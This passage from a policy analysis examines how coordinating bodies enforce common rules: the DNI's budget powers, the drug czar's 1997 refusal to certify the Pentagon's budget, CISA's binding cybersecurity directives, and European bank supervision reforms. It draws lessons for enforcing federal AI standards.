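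| Choosing agency heads | Defense had to seek his agreement but could go ahead without it | Departments need his agreement for more posts, but either side can take a disagreement to the president |

The DNI's power over the release of funds was a substitute for the single appropriation. After Congress votes money, the White House budget office releases it to departments, and it must now release national intelligence funds at the DNI's exclusive direction. The DNI can also attach conditions. The U.S. Code also lets the DNI audit how agencies carry out the budget, which addresses the problem that the DCI did not know how agencies spent their money.

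The caps on transfers are tight. In a single year the DNI may take less than $150 million from any one department or agency, and less than 5 per cent of its national intelligence money, unless the head of that body agrees to more. The dollar limit is stricter for any agency with more than $3 billion. From an agency with $10 billion, the DNI could take less than 1.5 per cent. The White House budget office must also approve each transfer. Besides the two-year limit on staff transfers, the Act allows the DNI to send no more than 100 people to a new national intelligence centre during its first year.

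Section 1018 of the Act protected the departments further. It required the president to issue guidelines so that the DNI would use the new powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the statutory responsibilities of department heads, as the U.S. Code puts it. The Defense Department had pushed for this clause. By January 2011, no president had issued the guidelines, and some observers took this to mean that DNIs had not used their powers forcefully enough for any department to want guidelines. Even so, department heads could cite the clause to object to a transfer of staff, and so delay it, according to *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (Hayden, McConnell and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the first two DNIs.

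### How far the new powers reached

Best and Cumming judged that the DNI had substantially more authority than the DCI, but thought its effect would depend on whether DNIs used it, whether the president and Congress backed them, and whether the budget process became open enough for a DNI to make informed decisions. Mike McConnell, the second DNI, complained in 2007 that he had no direct authority over any agency except the CIA, but he also conceded that his office had not fully explained its existing powers to the agencies. The House intelligence committee said it was disappointed that the DNI had not been more directive. In 2010 Congress gave the DNI power to review failures at individual agencies and more control over major systems whose costs had risen sharply.

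Wagner's experience with the FBI shows the limits of budget power. The new DNI's office wanted to expand an FBI intelligence programme, and the money had to come from the Defense Department, which had most of it. The office got the increase approved once, but the FBI's total budget stayed the same, so the bureau had to pay for the programme out of its law enforcement work. The DNI's decision was formally carried out, but it annoyed the FBI. Later, under James Clapper, the fourth DNI, some money moved from Defense to other departments, until the congressional subcommittees that fund Defense noticed and refused to support more transfers.

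The obstacle was that Congress and the White House budget office both divide federal spending by department, and the people responsible for each part protect it. A law that makes the DNI the final judge of the intelligence budget does not change those divisions. Several DNIs have said that they had more influence over the Defense Department's separate military intelligence budget, where their formal role is only to take part, than over the non-Defense parts of their own. Wagner believes that DNIs have done about as much as they can under the Act without new legislation or specific direction from the White House.

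Some of the better results came from arrangements that did not require the DNI to command anyone. In 2007 McConnell and the Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, gave the Pentagon's top intelligence official a second title under the DNI, which brought him into the DNI's decisions on policy and budgets. Clapper had agencies brief him before their budgets were final so that he could object in time. He also got a written agreement to review the FBI's budget in advance.

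The promotion rule, probably the cleverest of these arrangements, followed the example of the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, which required military officers to serve outside their own branch to win promotion. The 9/11 Commission credited that law with making the services work together much more closely. Hayden, McConnell and colleagues recall in *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty* that the 2004 Act told the DNI to make service in more than one intelligence agency a condition of promotion to posts the DNI would specify. This gives ambitious officials a personal reason to spend time at another agency, even if their bosses would rather keep them. The civilian scheme has been harder to run than the military one, and Michael Richter and Ronald Sanders, two of the officials who built it, now want a more formal and centralized version for senior leaders.

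Defenders of the office also value having somebody whose full-time job is to promote cooperation. Clapper, who held the post for six and a half years, stresses this in The Cipher Brief's *20 years later assessing the value of the ODNI*. Hayden and colleagues similarly describe the DNI as a coordinator who seldom gives orders. They admit that seeking consensus delayed reforms and gave agencies more chances to challenge the DNI's authority.

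### Staff cuts and a weaker office in 2025 and 2026

The DNI's office began with about 1,000 people from other parts of the community and had about 1,750 by 2024. This was less than 1 per cent of the community's government workforce, but critics saw an extra layer of bureaucracy. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut the staff by nearly half. More than 500 people had already left by then, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community*. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and President Trump replaced her for 40 days with Bill Pulte, a housing executive with no national security experience. Pulte sped up the cuts.

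Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, report broad agreement in both parties that the office had grown too large. But they quote Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence centre, as saying that the administration had fired people without rethinking what the office does. If he is right, the remaining staff have the same duties and less time to check what the agencies tell them.

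Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former prosecutor who now also leads the federal AI task force, became the ninth Senate-confirmed DNI (The American Conservative, *Jay Clayton Sworn in as Director of National Intelligence*). He told senators in July 2026 that the office should work like a board of directors, which sets priorities and resolves disputes but leaves operations to the agencies. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by late October he was undoing much of his two predecessors' work. He was also asking some former staff to come back, according to *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026), which cites NBC News. Most of them had been on loan to the office, which had sent them back to their home agencies. Reliance on borrowed staff had also been a weakness of the DCI's office. Such staff are easy to cut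 because they have another job to return to.

### The drug policy office and the Pentagon in 1997

The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy has a narrower budget power. It coordinates the anti-drug work of many agencies (more than 50 in 1997) and must certify whether each one's drug budget is adequate for the national strategy. In November 1997 its director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's draft budget for fiscal 1999. According to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997), the department had set aside $809 million for drug control, and McCaffrey wanted $141 million more, or about 17 per cent, for work in Latin America and along the Mexican border.

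The drug czar's office had not refused any department's budget since it opened nine years earlier, according to *Drug Czar Takes On New Enemy*, a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project. The next day, Defense Secretary William Cohen rejected the demand for more anti-drug spending as excessive (Aldinger, 1997, *Pentagon rejects demand to boost Anti-Drug budget*). His officials argued that meeting it would hurt other military programmes and give the anti-drug effort more money than it could use well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*.

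McCaffrey's refusal did not move any money, but it left President Clinton to choose publicly between his drug adviser and his Defense Secretary before sending his budget to Congress. The power to refuse is still useful to a coordinator, because a department that expects such a dispute may offer some money in advance. No director had refused in the previous nine years, perhaps because agencies had made such offers, or because earlier directors had avoided a fight they might lose. Congress kept the power in the *Office of National Drug Control Policy Reauthorization Act of 1998*.

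### Money and careers, or the president's support

Both cases suggest that a coordinator of agencies needs influence over their budgets and their officials' careers. Fining an agency would hurt the public it serves, while the official who ignored the standard would keep their job and salary. Withholding funds has some of the same drawback. A DNI who withheld the NSA's money over a breach of a personnel standard would damage the intelligence the DNI is supposed to provide, so the threat is not very credible. Career rules avoid this problem because they penalize individual officials, and early budget review avoids it because the agency can still change its plans before it loses money.

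However, the DNI gained influence over both money and appointments in 2004 and still struggled. The caps, section 1018 and the departments' right to appeal to the president may have limited the new powers too much. The Commission's stronger version might have worked better, but nobody has tried it. The other possible explanation is that formal powers matter less than the president's support.

When Mike McConnell was Director of National Intelligence (DNI), he once suggested to President Bush that he did not need to attend every morning briefing in the Oval Office. According to Hayden and colleagues, Bush replied that "it's all about 'informal authority' and your relationship with me", and that others would respond to the DNI according to how close he was to the president.

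Events in 2026 support Bush's view. In July, Pulte, the acting DNI, argued with the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, over how much of some classified documents to release. Pulte wanted to release more, but he backed down and began to defer to Ratcliffe, who by law reported to him. Ratcliffe, who was DNI in 2020 and 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), has become the administration's leading voice on intelligence, even though the 2004 Act made the CIA director junior to the DNI. Pulte had no background in intelligence and was only acting director, so a stronger DNI might not have backed down.

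The president's support probably matters more than statute in a major dispute between a coordinator and a powerful department, since the president can overrule either. But a president has time for only a few such disputes, and his support can pass to a rival or end with his term. Statutory powers matter more in routine work, such as reviewing budgets and staffing joint posts. A coordinator of federal AI standards would also do most of its enforcing through such work. If the coordinator lacked statutory powers, an agency could ignore a testing standard for years without the president hearing about it.

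## Federal cybersecurity: binding orders without penalties

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates cybersecurity for American civilian agencies and enforces common technical rules through its routine work. It can order agencies to fix a weakness in their computer systems by a certain date, and they are legally required to comply. CISA cannot fine an agency that misses the date, dismiss its officials or cut its budget, but agencies have still carried out some of its orders quickly.

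### Who does what under the 2014 Act

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 divides responsibility for federal cybersecurity among three bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the government's AI testing centre, writes security standards and guidelines. The White House budget office sets policy and oversees agencies' compliance with the standards. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles day-to-day administration, mostly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

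DHS's main tool is the binding operational directive, which *Title 44* of the U.S. Code defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. A directive may not conflict with NIST's standards, and the budget office can revise or repeal one that departs from the office's policies. Congress later let DHS issue emergency directives against substantial threats. It also let DHS search agencies' systems for intruders and weaknesses without asking first, which is an unusually strong right to information.

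The budget office, however, can penalize agencies. Under Title 40 of the U.S. Code, it may recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency, release less of the money Congress has approved, restrict how the agency spends it, or appoint someone else to buy the agency's technology. This threat has the same drawback as the Director of National Intelligence's power to withhold funds. An agency with old, insecure computers needs more money to replace them, so a cut would keep them in use longer.

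### The email order of 2017

Anyone can send an email that appears to come from a government address. A protocol called DMARC lets the owner of an internet domain publish instructions for how other mail servers should handle messages that fail an authenticity check. The owner can ask them to do nothing, put the message in the junk folder or reject it. Only rejection keeps the forgery from reaching the recipient at all.

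NIST had published guidance on email authentication in September 2016, and the Federal Trade Commission had recommended it to businesses in March 2017, but most agencies had not acted on it. Federal News Network reported that Senator Ron Wyden wrote to DHS asking for a binding order. DHS issued directive 18-01 on 16 October 2017. CISA's *BOD 18-01* gave agencies 30 days to submit a plan, 90 days to publish at least a minimal DMARC record for every domain, and a year to set every domain's DMARC policy to "reject". It also required them to encrypt their public websites and report progress every month, which DHS checked with its own scans.

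Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* reports counts of federal domains by Agari, a company that sells email security. When DHS announced the order, about 18 per cent of domains had a DMARC record and fewer than 10 per cent used the reject policy. On the day before the deadline a year later, 85 per cent of 1,144 domains had a record and 74 per cent used the reject policy.

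Other counts were lower. *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow*, from the rival vendor Valimail, reported that 57 per cent of 1,315 domains were at reject on 17 October 2018. Valimail's longer list explains only part of the difference, since Agari's 851 compliant domains would still be 65 per cent of it. CircleID's *Most Government Domains in the US Have Adopted Email Authentication Program* (2018) put compliance at 60.5 per cent. On any of these figures, a large minority of domains missed the deadline, but compliance had increased severalfold in a year. Adoption later passed 91 per cent, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on Chilean cybersecurity that takes the figure from another source.

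Organisations outside the order adopted DMARC less widely. In early 2018, 68 per cent of federal domains had it, against 50 per cent in the technology sector, 36 per cent among banks and 26 per cent in health care, according to Valimail data in i360Gov's *government leads major industries in email security*. Shortly before the October deadline, 81 per cent of the domains under the order had a record, against 33 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found valid records for only 4.6 per cent of the million most popular websites in October 2017.

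These comparisons are rough because they show levels at one moment instead of changes over time. A large company may also find DMARC harder to adopt, since many outside firms send mail on its behalf. Federal adoption was already rising before the order. The Internet Society reported that the number of top agencies' sites with valid records nearly doubled between May and the end of October 2017, and the order came only in the last two weeks of that period.

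The timing still suggests that the order caused most of the increase. According to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, Agari's count rose from 34 per cent in November 2017 to 47 per cent in December, just before the first DMARC deadline in January. Valimail's count of domains at reject rose by seven percentage points in the last weeks before the final deadline. A general trend towards better email security would not have sped up just before DHS's deadlines.

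### The orders to repair exploited flaws

Federal agencies have more software security flaws than they can repair at once, so they need to know which ones matter most. Directive 22-01, from November 2021, created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have used. CISA kept adding to it, and each entry had a deadline for repair. The default was two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021. Agencies had to report their progress, but those that missed a deadline faced no penalty, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out.

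An earlier order of the same kind, directive 15-01, gives a better idea of how quickly agencies repair flaws. From May 2015, agencies had 30 days to repair any critical flaw that DHS found when it scanned their internet-facing systems, and DHS sent each agency a weekly report of its findings. The figures below come from those scans, as published in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

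| Year from 21 May | Repaired within 30 days | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

Agencies made these repairs much faster in the second year and stayed fast in the third. DHS credits this partly to the directive, because agencies previously had no deadline for such repairs. But the figures don't cover any year before the directive or any organisations not subject to it, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

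DHS blames the 24-percentage-point fall in the on-time rate in the fourth year on a 35-day government shutdown, when many of the people who repair flaws were on forced leave. If flaws appeared evenly through the year, the shutdown can explain only part of the fall, because it overlapped with the 30-day repair period for only about 18 per cent of flaws, those found within a span of about 65 days. A backlog after the shutdown may account for some of the rest.

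CISA has replaced both orders. In April 2019 it shortened the limit for critical flaws to 15 days. On 10 June 2026 it issued directive 26-04, which supersedes both the 2019 order and directive 22-01, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). The catalogue continues, but whether a flaw is listed there is now one of four factors that set the repair deadline. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists the others as whether the system is exposed to the public, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Agencies must repair flaws with the most dangerous combination of factors within three days and can defer low-risk repairs. They have 180 days, until early December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so there are no results yet. No later directive appears to have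 replaced the email order.

### Why agencies obeyed

The email order specified exactly what agencies had to do. An official could not claim to have adopted a "reasonable" DMARC policy, because a domain's DMARC record is either set to "reject" or it isn't. The record is also public, so DHS could scan every domain, as could vendors and journalists, who published their own counts. The probability of detection, one term in the deterrence condition, was therefore close to 100 per cent.

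The order also set deadlines, so it was clear when an agency was late, and DHS could then raise the matter with people who had more power over the agency. Under an emergency directive of January 2019, for example, CISA's director would contact senior officials from 6 February at agencies that had not finished. Two days later, CISA would report each agency's status to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the budget office. The budget office also reports to Congress every year on how well agencies comply with security standards. An official who ignored CISA might therefore have to explain the delay to the people who decide the agency's budget.

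FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) reports that other agencies were sceptical when CISA's predecessor began to issue directives. But Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at DHS, told Federal News Network that the power to mandate improvements instead of suggesting them had become extremely valuable. The example of DMARC supports her view, since NIST's guidance on it had been available for a year before the order with little effect.

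The order was also easy to obey. An agency gains nothing from forged emails in its name, so refusing would have spared it only the work of setting up DMARC, and the prospect of embarrassment could outweigh that. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation. Their objection applies only in part, because agencies did change their conduct, but DMARC is still poor evidence about orders that are much harder to obey.

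A less successful directive required work that was harder to check and to carry out. In September 2016, DHS gave agencies 45 days to secure certain network devices against known hacking tools. The devices were inside agencies' networks, where the scans could not reach, so DHS had to rely on the agencies' own reports. Agencies had secured about half the devices after six months and reported finishing in October 2018, almost two years late. CISA declared the work complete across the government, but two of the 12 agencies GAO examined could not show that they had met the requirements.

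CISA said it had neither an automated way to check devices inside agencies' networks nor the staff to do it by hand. The delay also arose because some agencies had to replace large amounts of old equipment. It is therefore unclear how much of the delay in carrying out the device order came from weak checking and how much from high cost. The doubtful completion report is better evidence of the effect of weak checking, because a scan like those used for email would have shown whether the work was complete.

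A precise order can also be wrong. The email directive told agencies to disable 3DES, an old encryption method, on their mail servers by February 2018. Agencies could not easily do this, and in September DHS issued a *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01*. GAO found that DHS often consulted NIST only a week or two before issuing a directive and did not always use NIST's comments. The government's purchasing agency said DHS had not consulted it about suppliers before the email order. Earlier consultation might have exposed the problem before the deadline.

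### What the directives do not reach

CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. The law gives much of the authority over the defence and intelligence systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. A common rule for federal AI would probably face the same demand for exemptions, and the exempt agencies would include some of the most consequential users of AI. The new repair directive also does not cover contractors. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with those that run or support federal systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

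An agency can meet the directives without being secure. In the year to May 2017, agencies repaired 87 per cent of critical flaws on time. GAO reports that for fiscal 2017, which covers much of the same period, the budget office rated 10 of 23 civilian agencies "at risk" in how they managed cybersecurity overall. The 2014 Act also requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's whole security programme, usually by its inspector general, an internal watchdog. These evaluations cover matters that scans cannot detect, such as whether an agency trains its staff properly and could recover from an attack. *Federal Information Security*, a 2019 GAO report, found that deficiencies at selected agencies indicated ineffective policies and practices.

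The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made about 1,700 recommendations on information security from fiscal 2015 to 2019, and agencies had not carried out about 650 of them by September 2019. GAO can publish its findings and tell Congress, but its recommendations are not binding. The backlog shows that many recommendations are not carried out when publicity is the only pressure. It does not prove that a directive would have worked better, because many of the recommendations required more than a change of settings and agencies had had little time to act on the latest ones.

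DHS has struggled with the checks that need expert judgement. It was supposed to lead assessments in which specialists study how the government's most important systems are built and try to break into them. It completed 61 of the 142 required assessments in fiscal 2018 and 73 of 142 in fiscal 2019.

CISA lost many of its staff in 2025 and 2026. The losses probably affect assessments and follow-up with late agencies more than scanning, which is largely automatic. If so, CISA can still tell whether an agency has repaired a known flaw on a public website, but it will know less about whether the agency could withstand a determined attacker. The new directive adds to the work by requiring agencies, in some cases, to check whether an intruder got in before the repair.

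### Which AI requirements are easy to check

A rule that AI developers must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will manage dangerous capabilities, resembles the email order. Anyone can check whether the document exists and has the required sections. Publishing it also costs little, so a deadline and a public list of late developers might be enough to get most developers to comply.

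Incident reporting is harder to check. Once a regulator knows about an incident, it can easily check whether the developer reported it on time. But if an AI system causes an incident inside the company and nobody outside notices, the regulator is in the position CISA was in with the network devices. It has to trust the developer's account unless it can inspect records or hear from employees.

The hardest question is whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because somebody has to attack them and decide how much the successful attacks matter. This work resembles the in-depth assessments that DHS could not complete even when agencies had a legal duty to cooperate. A developer may also lose a lot of money by delaying a release to improve its safeguards, whereas an agency lost almost nothing by setting up DMARC.

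A regulator could turn part of the question into requirements that are easy to check. For instance, it could require developers to give outside testers access to a model for 30 days before release and to answer each serious finding in writing. CISA's experience suggests that developers would mostly comply if others could see whether they had. But the regulator would still need its own experts to judge the answers.

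## European bank supervision: common rules applied by national authorities

CISA itself checks whether agencies have carried out many of its orders. A body that writes common rules for several countries often has to leave the checking to national authorities, which may apply the same rule differently. The European Union supervised its banks this way until 2014. From 2004 to 2010, it had only a weak committee to get national authorities to apply the rules consistently. After the financial crisis, it gave central bodies more power in two steps, first by creating an agency with some authority over national supervisors, and then by having the European Central Bank (ECB) supervise the largest banks directly.

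A bank supervisor examines whether a bank is soundly run and has enough capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Much of this requires judgement, for example about how many borrowers will fail to repay. Two competent supervisors can apply the same rule to the same accounts and disagree, which makes it hard to tell an honest difference of opinion from leniency.

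### A committee with guidelines and 30 staff

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), made up of the EU's national supervisors and central banks, began work in January 2004. It advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, and wrote guidelines on matters such as outsourcing and how supervisors should check banks' risk models. *Commission Decision 2009/78/EC* (2009), which renewed the Committee's mandate, stated that it "does not have any regulatory powers". A supervisor that ignored a guideline only had to be prepared to explain why. The Committee could mediate between supervisors, but neither side had to accept the result.

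The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) had its secretariat in London and borrowed its staff from the member authorities. According to its *Annual Report 2010*, CEBS passed on about 30 full-time posts when it closed. It conducted no mediation in its last year. Supervisors may have had no serious disputes, but they also had little reason to bring one to a mediator whose ruling they could ignore.

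In 2008 the Commission asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how to improve supervision. The group's February 2009 report found serious failures in supervision, though it did not count them among the primary causes of the crisis. CEBS and its sister committees for insurance and securities had too few resources to do much peer review or to identify risks across a whole industry. They also had no legal power to make decisions, so they could not agree on and carry out a common response to short-selling or money-market funds during the crisis. The group thought this lack of power had also kept the committees from developing procedures for making decisions quickly.

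Too often, national supervisors were not frank with each other about the weaknesses of the banks they supervised, and their powers and sanctions differed widely. Icelandic banks had opened branches in other countries, where the local authorities had to rely on Iceland's supervision and could do little to challenge it.

The group wanted three European authorities with binding powers to replace the three existing committees, known as the Level 3 Committees, while national supervisors continued day-to-day supervision. The committees welcomed the proposal and asked for more resources and for budgetary and legal independence.

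### The stress test of July 2010

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. CEBS ran one in 2009 but kept the results confidential. According to The Global Treasurer's *CEBS says European stress testing results to be kept secret* (2009), the test was not meant to identify individual banks in need of capital. In 2010 governments asked for a second test, and this time CEBS published a result for each bank.

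The test covered 91 banks. They and their national supervisors applied common scenarios to the banks' own risk models. To pass, a bank had to keep a Tier 1 ratio of at least 6 per cent at the end of 2011 under the adverse scenario, compared with a legal minimum of 4 per cent. This ratio compares a bank's better-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. CEBS (2010) put total losses under that scenario at €566 billion over two years, but the average ratio fell only from 10.3 to 9.2 per cent. The capital counted in that average included about €197 billion that governments had already put in.

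Seven banks failed the stress test and together needed €3.5 billion, according to the executive summary reposted by ForexLive (2010). Another 20 had ratios between 6 and 7 per cent (BIS's *EU bank stress tests*). CEBS could not order the seven to raise the money. Its chairman said they would have to agree a plan with their own supervisors (Cayman Compass' *Seven EU banks fail stress test*).

Both Irish banks in the test, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue of €85 billion, of which up to €35 billion was for its banks. In March 2011 a stricter test by the Irish central bank found that four Irish banks, including these two, needed another €24 billion. That was almost seven times the shortfall CEBS had found in the whole EU. The comparison is a little unfair to CEBS, because the second test had a higher pass mark and conditions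 had worsened in between, but the CEBS test still gave little warning of a collapse four months away.

National leniency is only part of the explanation. Critics complained at the time that the test left out the default of a euro-area government. The test therefore did not reduce the value of the government bonds that banks planned to hold rather than trade, which according to the BIS were the vast majority of their holdings. This flaw was in the common design, so stricter national supervisors applying the same scenarios would not have corrected it. As with the whaling quotas, the members could all comply with a standard that missed the danger. CEBS's structure may have contributed to the flaw, since the supervisors who helped prepare the test were also responsible for the banks it would embarrass.

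Publication did help. Banks had to disclose how much they had lent to each European government. Analysts welcomed this data, which was consistent for the first time and let them estimate the effect of a government default themselves.

### The European Banking Authority and the Meroni doctrine

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS on 1 January 2011. It gained powers of four main kinds:

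- **Technical standards.** The EBA drafts detailed rules, and once the Commission adopts them they are directly binding law in every member state.
- **Mediation.** If supervisors of a cross-border bank cannot agree on certain matters, the EBA can settle the dispute with a binding decision.
- **Breach of law.** The EBA can investigate a national supervisor that fails to apply EU banking law and recommend what it should do. If the supervisor refuses, the Commission can issue a formal opinion (EU Monitor's *Regulation 2010/1093*). As a last resort, the EBA can address a decision to the bank itself where the rule in question is directly applicable.
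- **Guidelines.** These are still not binding, but supervisors and banks "must make every effort to comply". A supervisor has to tell the EBA whether it will comply and, if not, why.

The last change was only partly new, because CEBS's guidelines already worked on a comply-or-explain basis. The main differences are that the law now sets a deadline for supervisors to answer, and the EBA publishes the fact that a supervisor has declined to comply.

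The EBA can draft technical standards but not adopt them because of a doctrine from a 1958 European Court of Justice ruling. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion would shift responsibility from the institution that holds it under the treaty to a body the treaty does not mention.

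The EBA is an agency, so lawmakers designed it with this limit in mind. The Commission turns the EBA's drafts into law, but must send them back to the EBA before amending or rejecting them. The EBA can overrule a national supervisor only in situations specified in its founding regulation. It can order supervisors to act in an emergency, but the Council, made up of the member states' governments, decides whether there is one. In 2011 the EBA had no power to fine banks or supervisors.

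The doctrine still allows EU agencies some strong powers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EBA's counterpart for securities, has been able to fine credit rating agencies since 2011, under a law that lists the infringements and sets the basic amount for each. In 2014 the Court also upheld ESMA's power to ban short-selling in an emergency, because the law closely defined when it could do so. But an EU agency cannot easily get the freedom to decide case by case what the public interest requires, which is a large part of supervising a bank.

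The EBA's governance weakened it further. The heads of the national supervisors are the voting members of its main board, while the Commission and the ECB attend without a vote. The board therefore has to decide whether its own members' authorities have broken the law. In 2019 EBA staff investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors over Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled some €200 billion of suspicious payments, but the board rejected the proposed finding of a breach. Its members may have had sound legal reasons, but they also knew that their own authorities could be investigated next.

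Funding was less of a problem, but it was not secure. CEBS expected the EBA to need about 120 staff by 2013, four times as many as it began with. National authorities paid 60 per cent of its budget and the EU 40 per cent. The first budget received final approval only days before the EBA opened, and its staff had prepared for the possibility that it would not be approved.

### Direct supervision by the European Central Bank

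The de Larosière Group had considered and rejected making the ECB a bank supervisor. It feared that supervision would interfere with the ECB's main job of keeping prices stable and expose it to political pressure whenever a bank needed public money. The ECB also did not set monetary policy for countries outside the euro, and it could not supervise insurers under the treaty.

The euro crisis overcame these objections. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put capital directly into banks, but only once there was an effective single supervisor. Governments that might have to pay for another country's banks did not want to rely on that country's own assessment of those banks. The treaty already allowed the Council to give supervisory tasks to the ECB, so the Meroni doctrine was less of an obstacle than it would have been for an agency. The EBA continued to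 draft rules for the whole EU, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1022/2013* (2013) adapted the EBA to the ECB's new role.

The ECB took over bank supervision in November 2014. It directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, about 120 at the start, which held more than 80 per cent of the area's banking assets. A bank normally qualifies if it has assets above €30 billion or is among the three largest in its country. National authorities supervise the others under the ECB's general oversight, and the ECB can take over direct supervision of any of them.

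Each large bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB coordinator, usually from outside the bank's home country, leads the team. The national members contribute their knowledge of the bank but no longer make decisions about it.

The ECB can demand more capital, remove managers and withdraw a bank's licence. If a bank breaches directly applicable EU law, the ECB can fine it up to twice what it gained from the breach or up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. If the rule is in national law, the ECB has to ask the national authority to open proceedings, so it still depends partly on national authorities.

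Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through an annual fee based on their size and the riskiness of their assets. The fees came to about €326 million for the first 14 months. The ECB calculates them from its own costs, so unlike the EBA, it does not have to ask governments for the money each year.

Industry fees can make a supervisor dependent on the firms it supervises, mainly when those firms can leave its supervision. American banks can choose between state and national charters, partly on the basis of supervisory fees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a savings institution, which moved it to a different federal regulator after its existing ones had become more critical. A large euro-area bank has no comparable choice, short of moving its business out of the system.

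### The same American banks under two examiners

Europe's reforms were based on the assumption that national authorities would apply common rules differently. The best test of this assumption comes from the United States. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares each bank with itself under tough and lenient supervisors. Comparing different banks would prove little, because risky banks may seek out lenient supervisors.

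Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, with inspections 12 or 18 months apart. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of it, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The schedule is fixed in advance, so the bank cannot choose its examiner, and an agency cannot wait until the bank is in trouble to inspect it. Both examiners use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. If they applied it in the same way, a bank's rating should not depend on which agency examined it.

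They did depend on it. The table shows who made the changes in rating between 1996 and 2010.

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Downgrades of Federal Reserve members | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades of other state banks | 60% | 40% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often as state examiners (62 against 38), so "almost twice as often" in the abstract is a slight overstatement. Most inspections did not change the rating. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened it on average by about a third of its usual variation within a bank. The gap was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

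Banks also reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some had begun to adjust their accounts as the federal inspection approached, so the study probably understates the difference between the two kinds of examiner.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the arrangement is a sensible division of labour, with a quick state inspection followed by a thorough federal one, because state examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough inspection.

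States whose regulators were more lenient than federal regulators had more bank failures, and failed banks there sold at larger discounts. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a bad local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures. But the difference between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted whether it would later fail.

Concern for the local economy was the main reason for the leniency, and local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor. State agencies also had less money and fewer trained staff. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the suspicion that examiners go easy on banks they hope to work for. Conscientious officials can therefore enforce a common rule unevenly just because they see how strict enforcement would hurt their neighbours. The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels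 and the member states, so a national authority might be lenient with a large local employer for the same reason.

The study covers fairly small banks in good condition. Banks left the rotation if their last rating was worse than 2, and Federal Reserve members had to have less than $10 billion in assets. Co-author Amit Seru says the results hold when weaker banks are included, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

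Federal supervision does not guarantee strictness either. Washington Mutual, with assets of about $300 billion, became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the bank's two federal regulators acting too late because they were inconsistent.

### What a distant supervisor does not know

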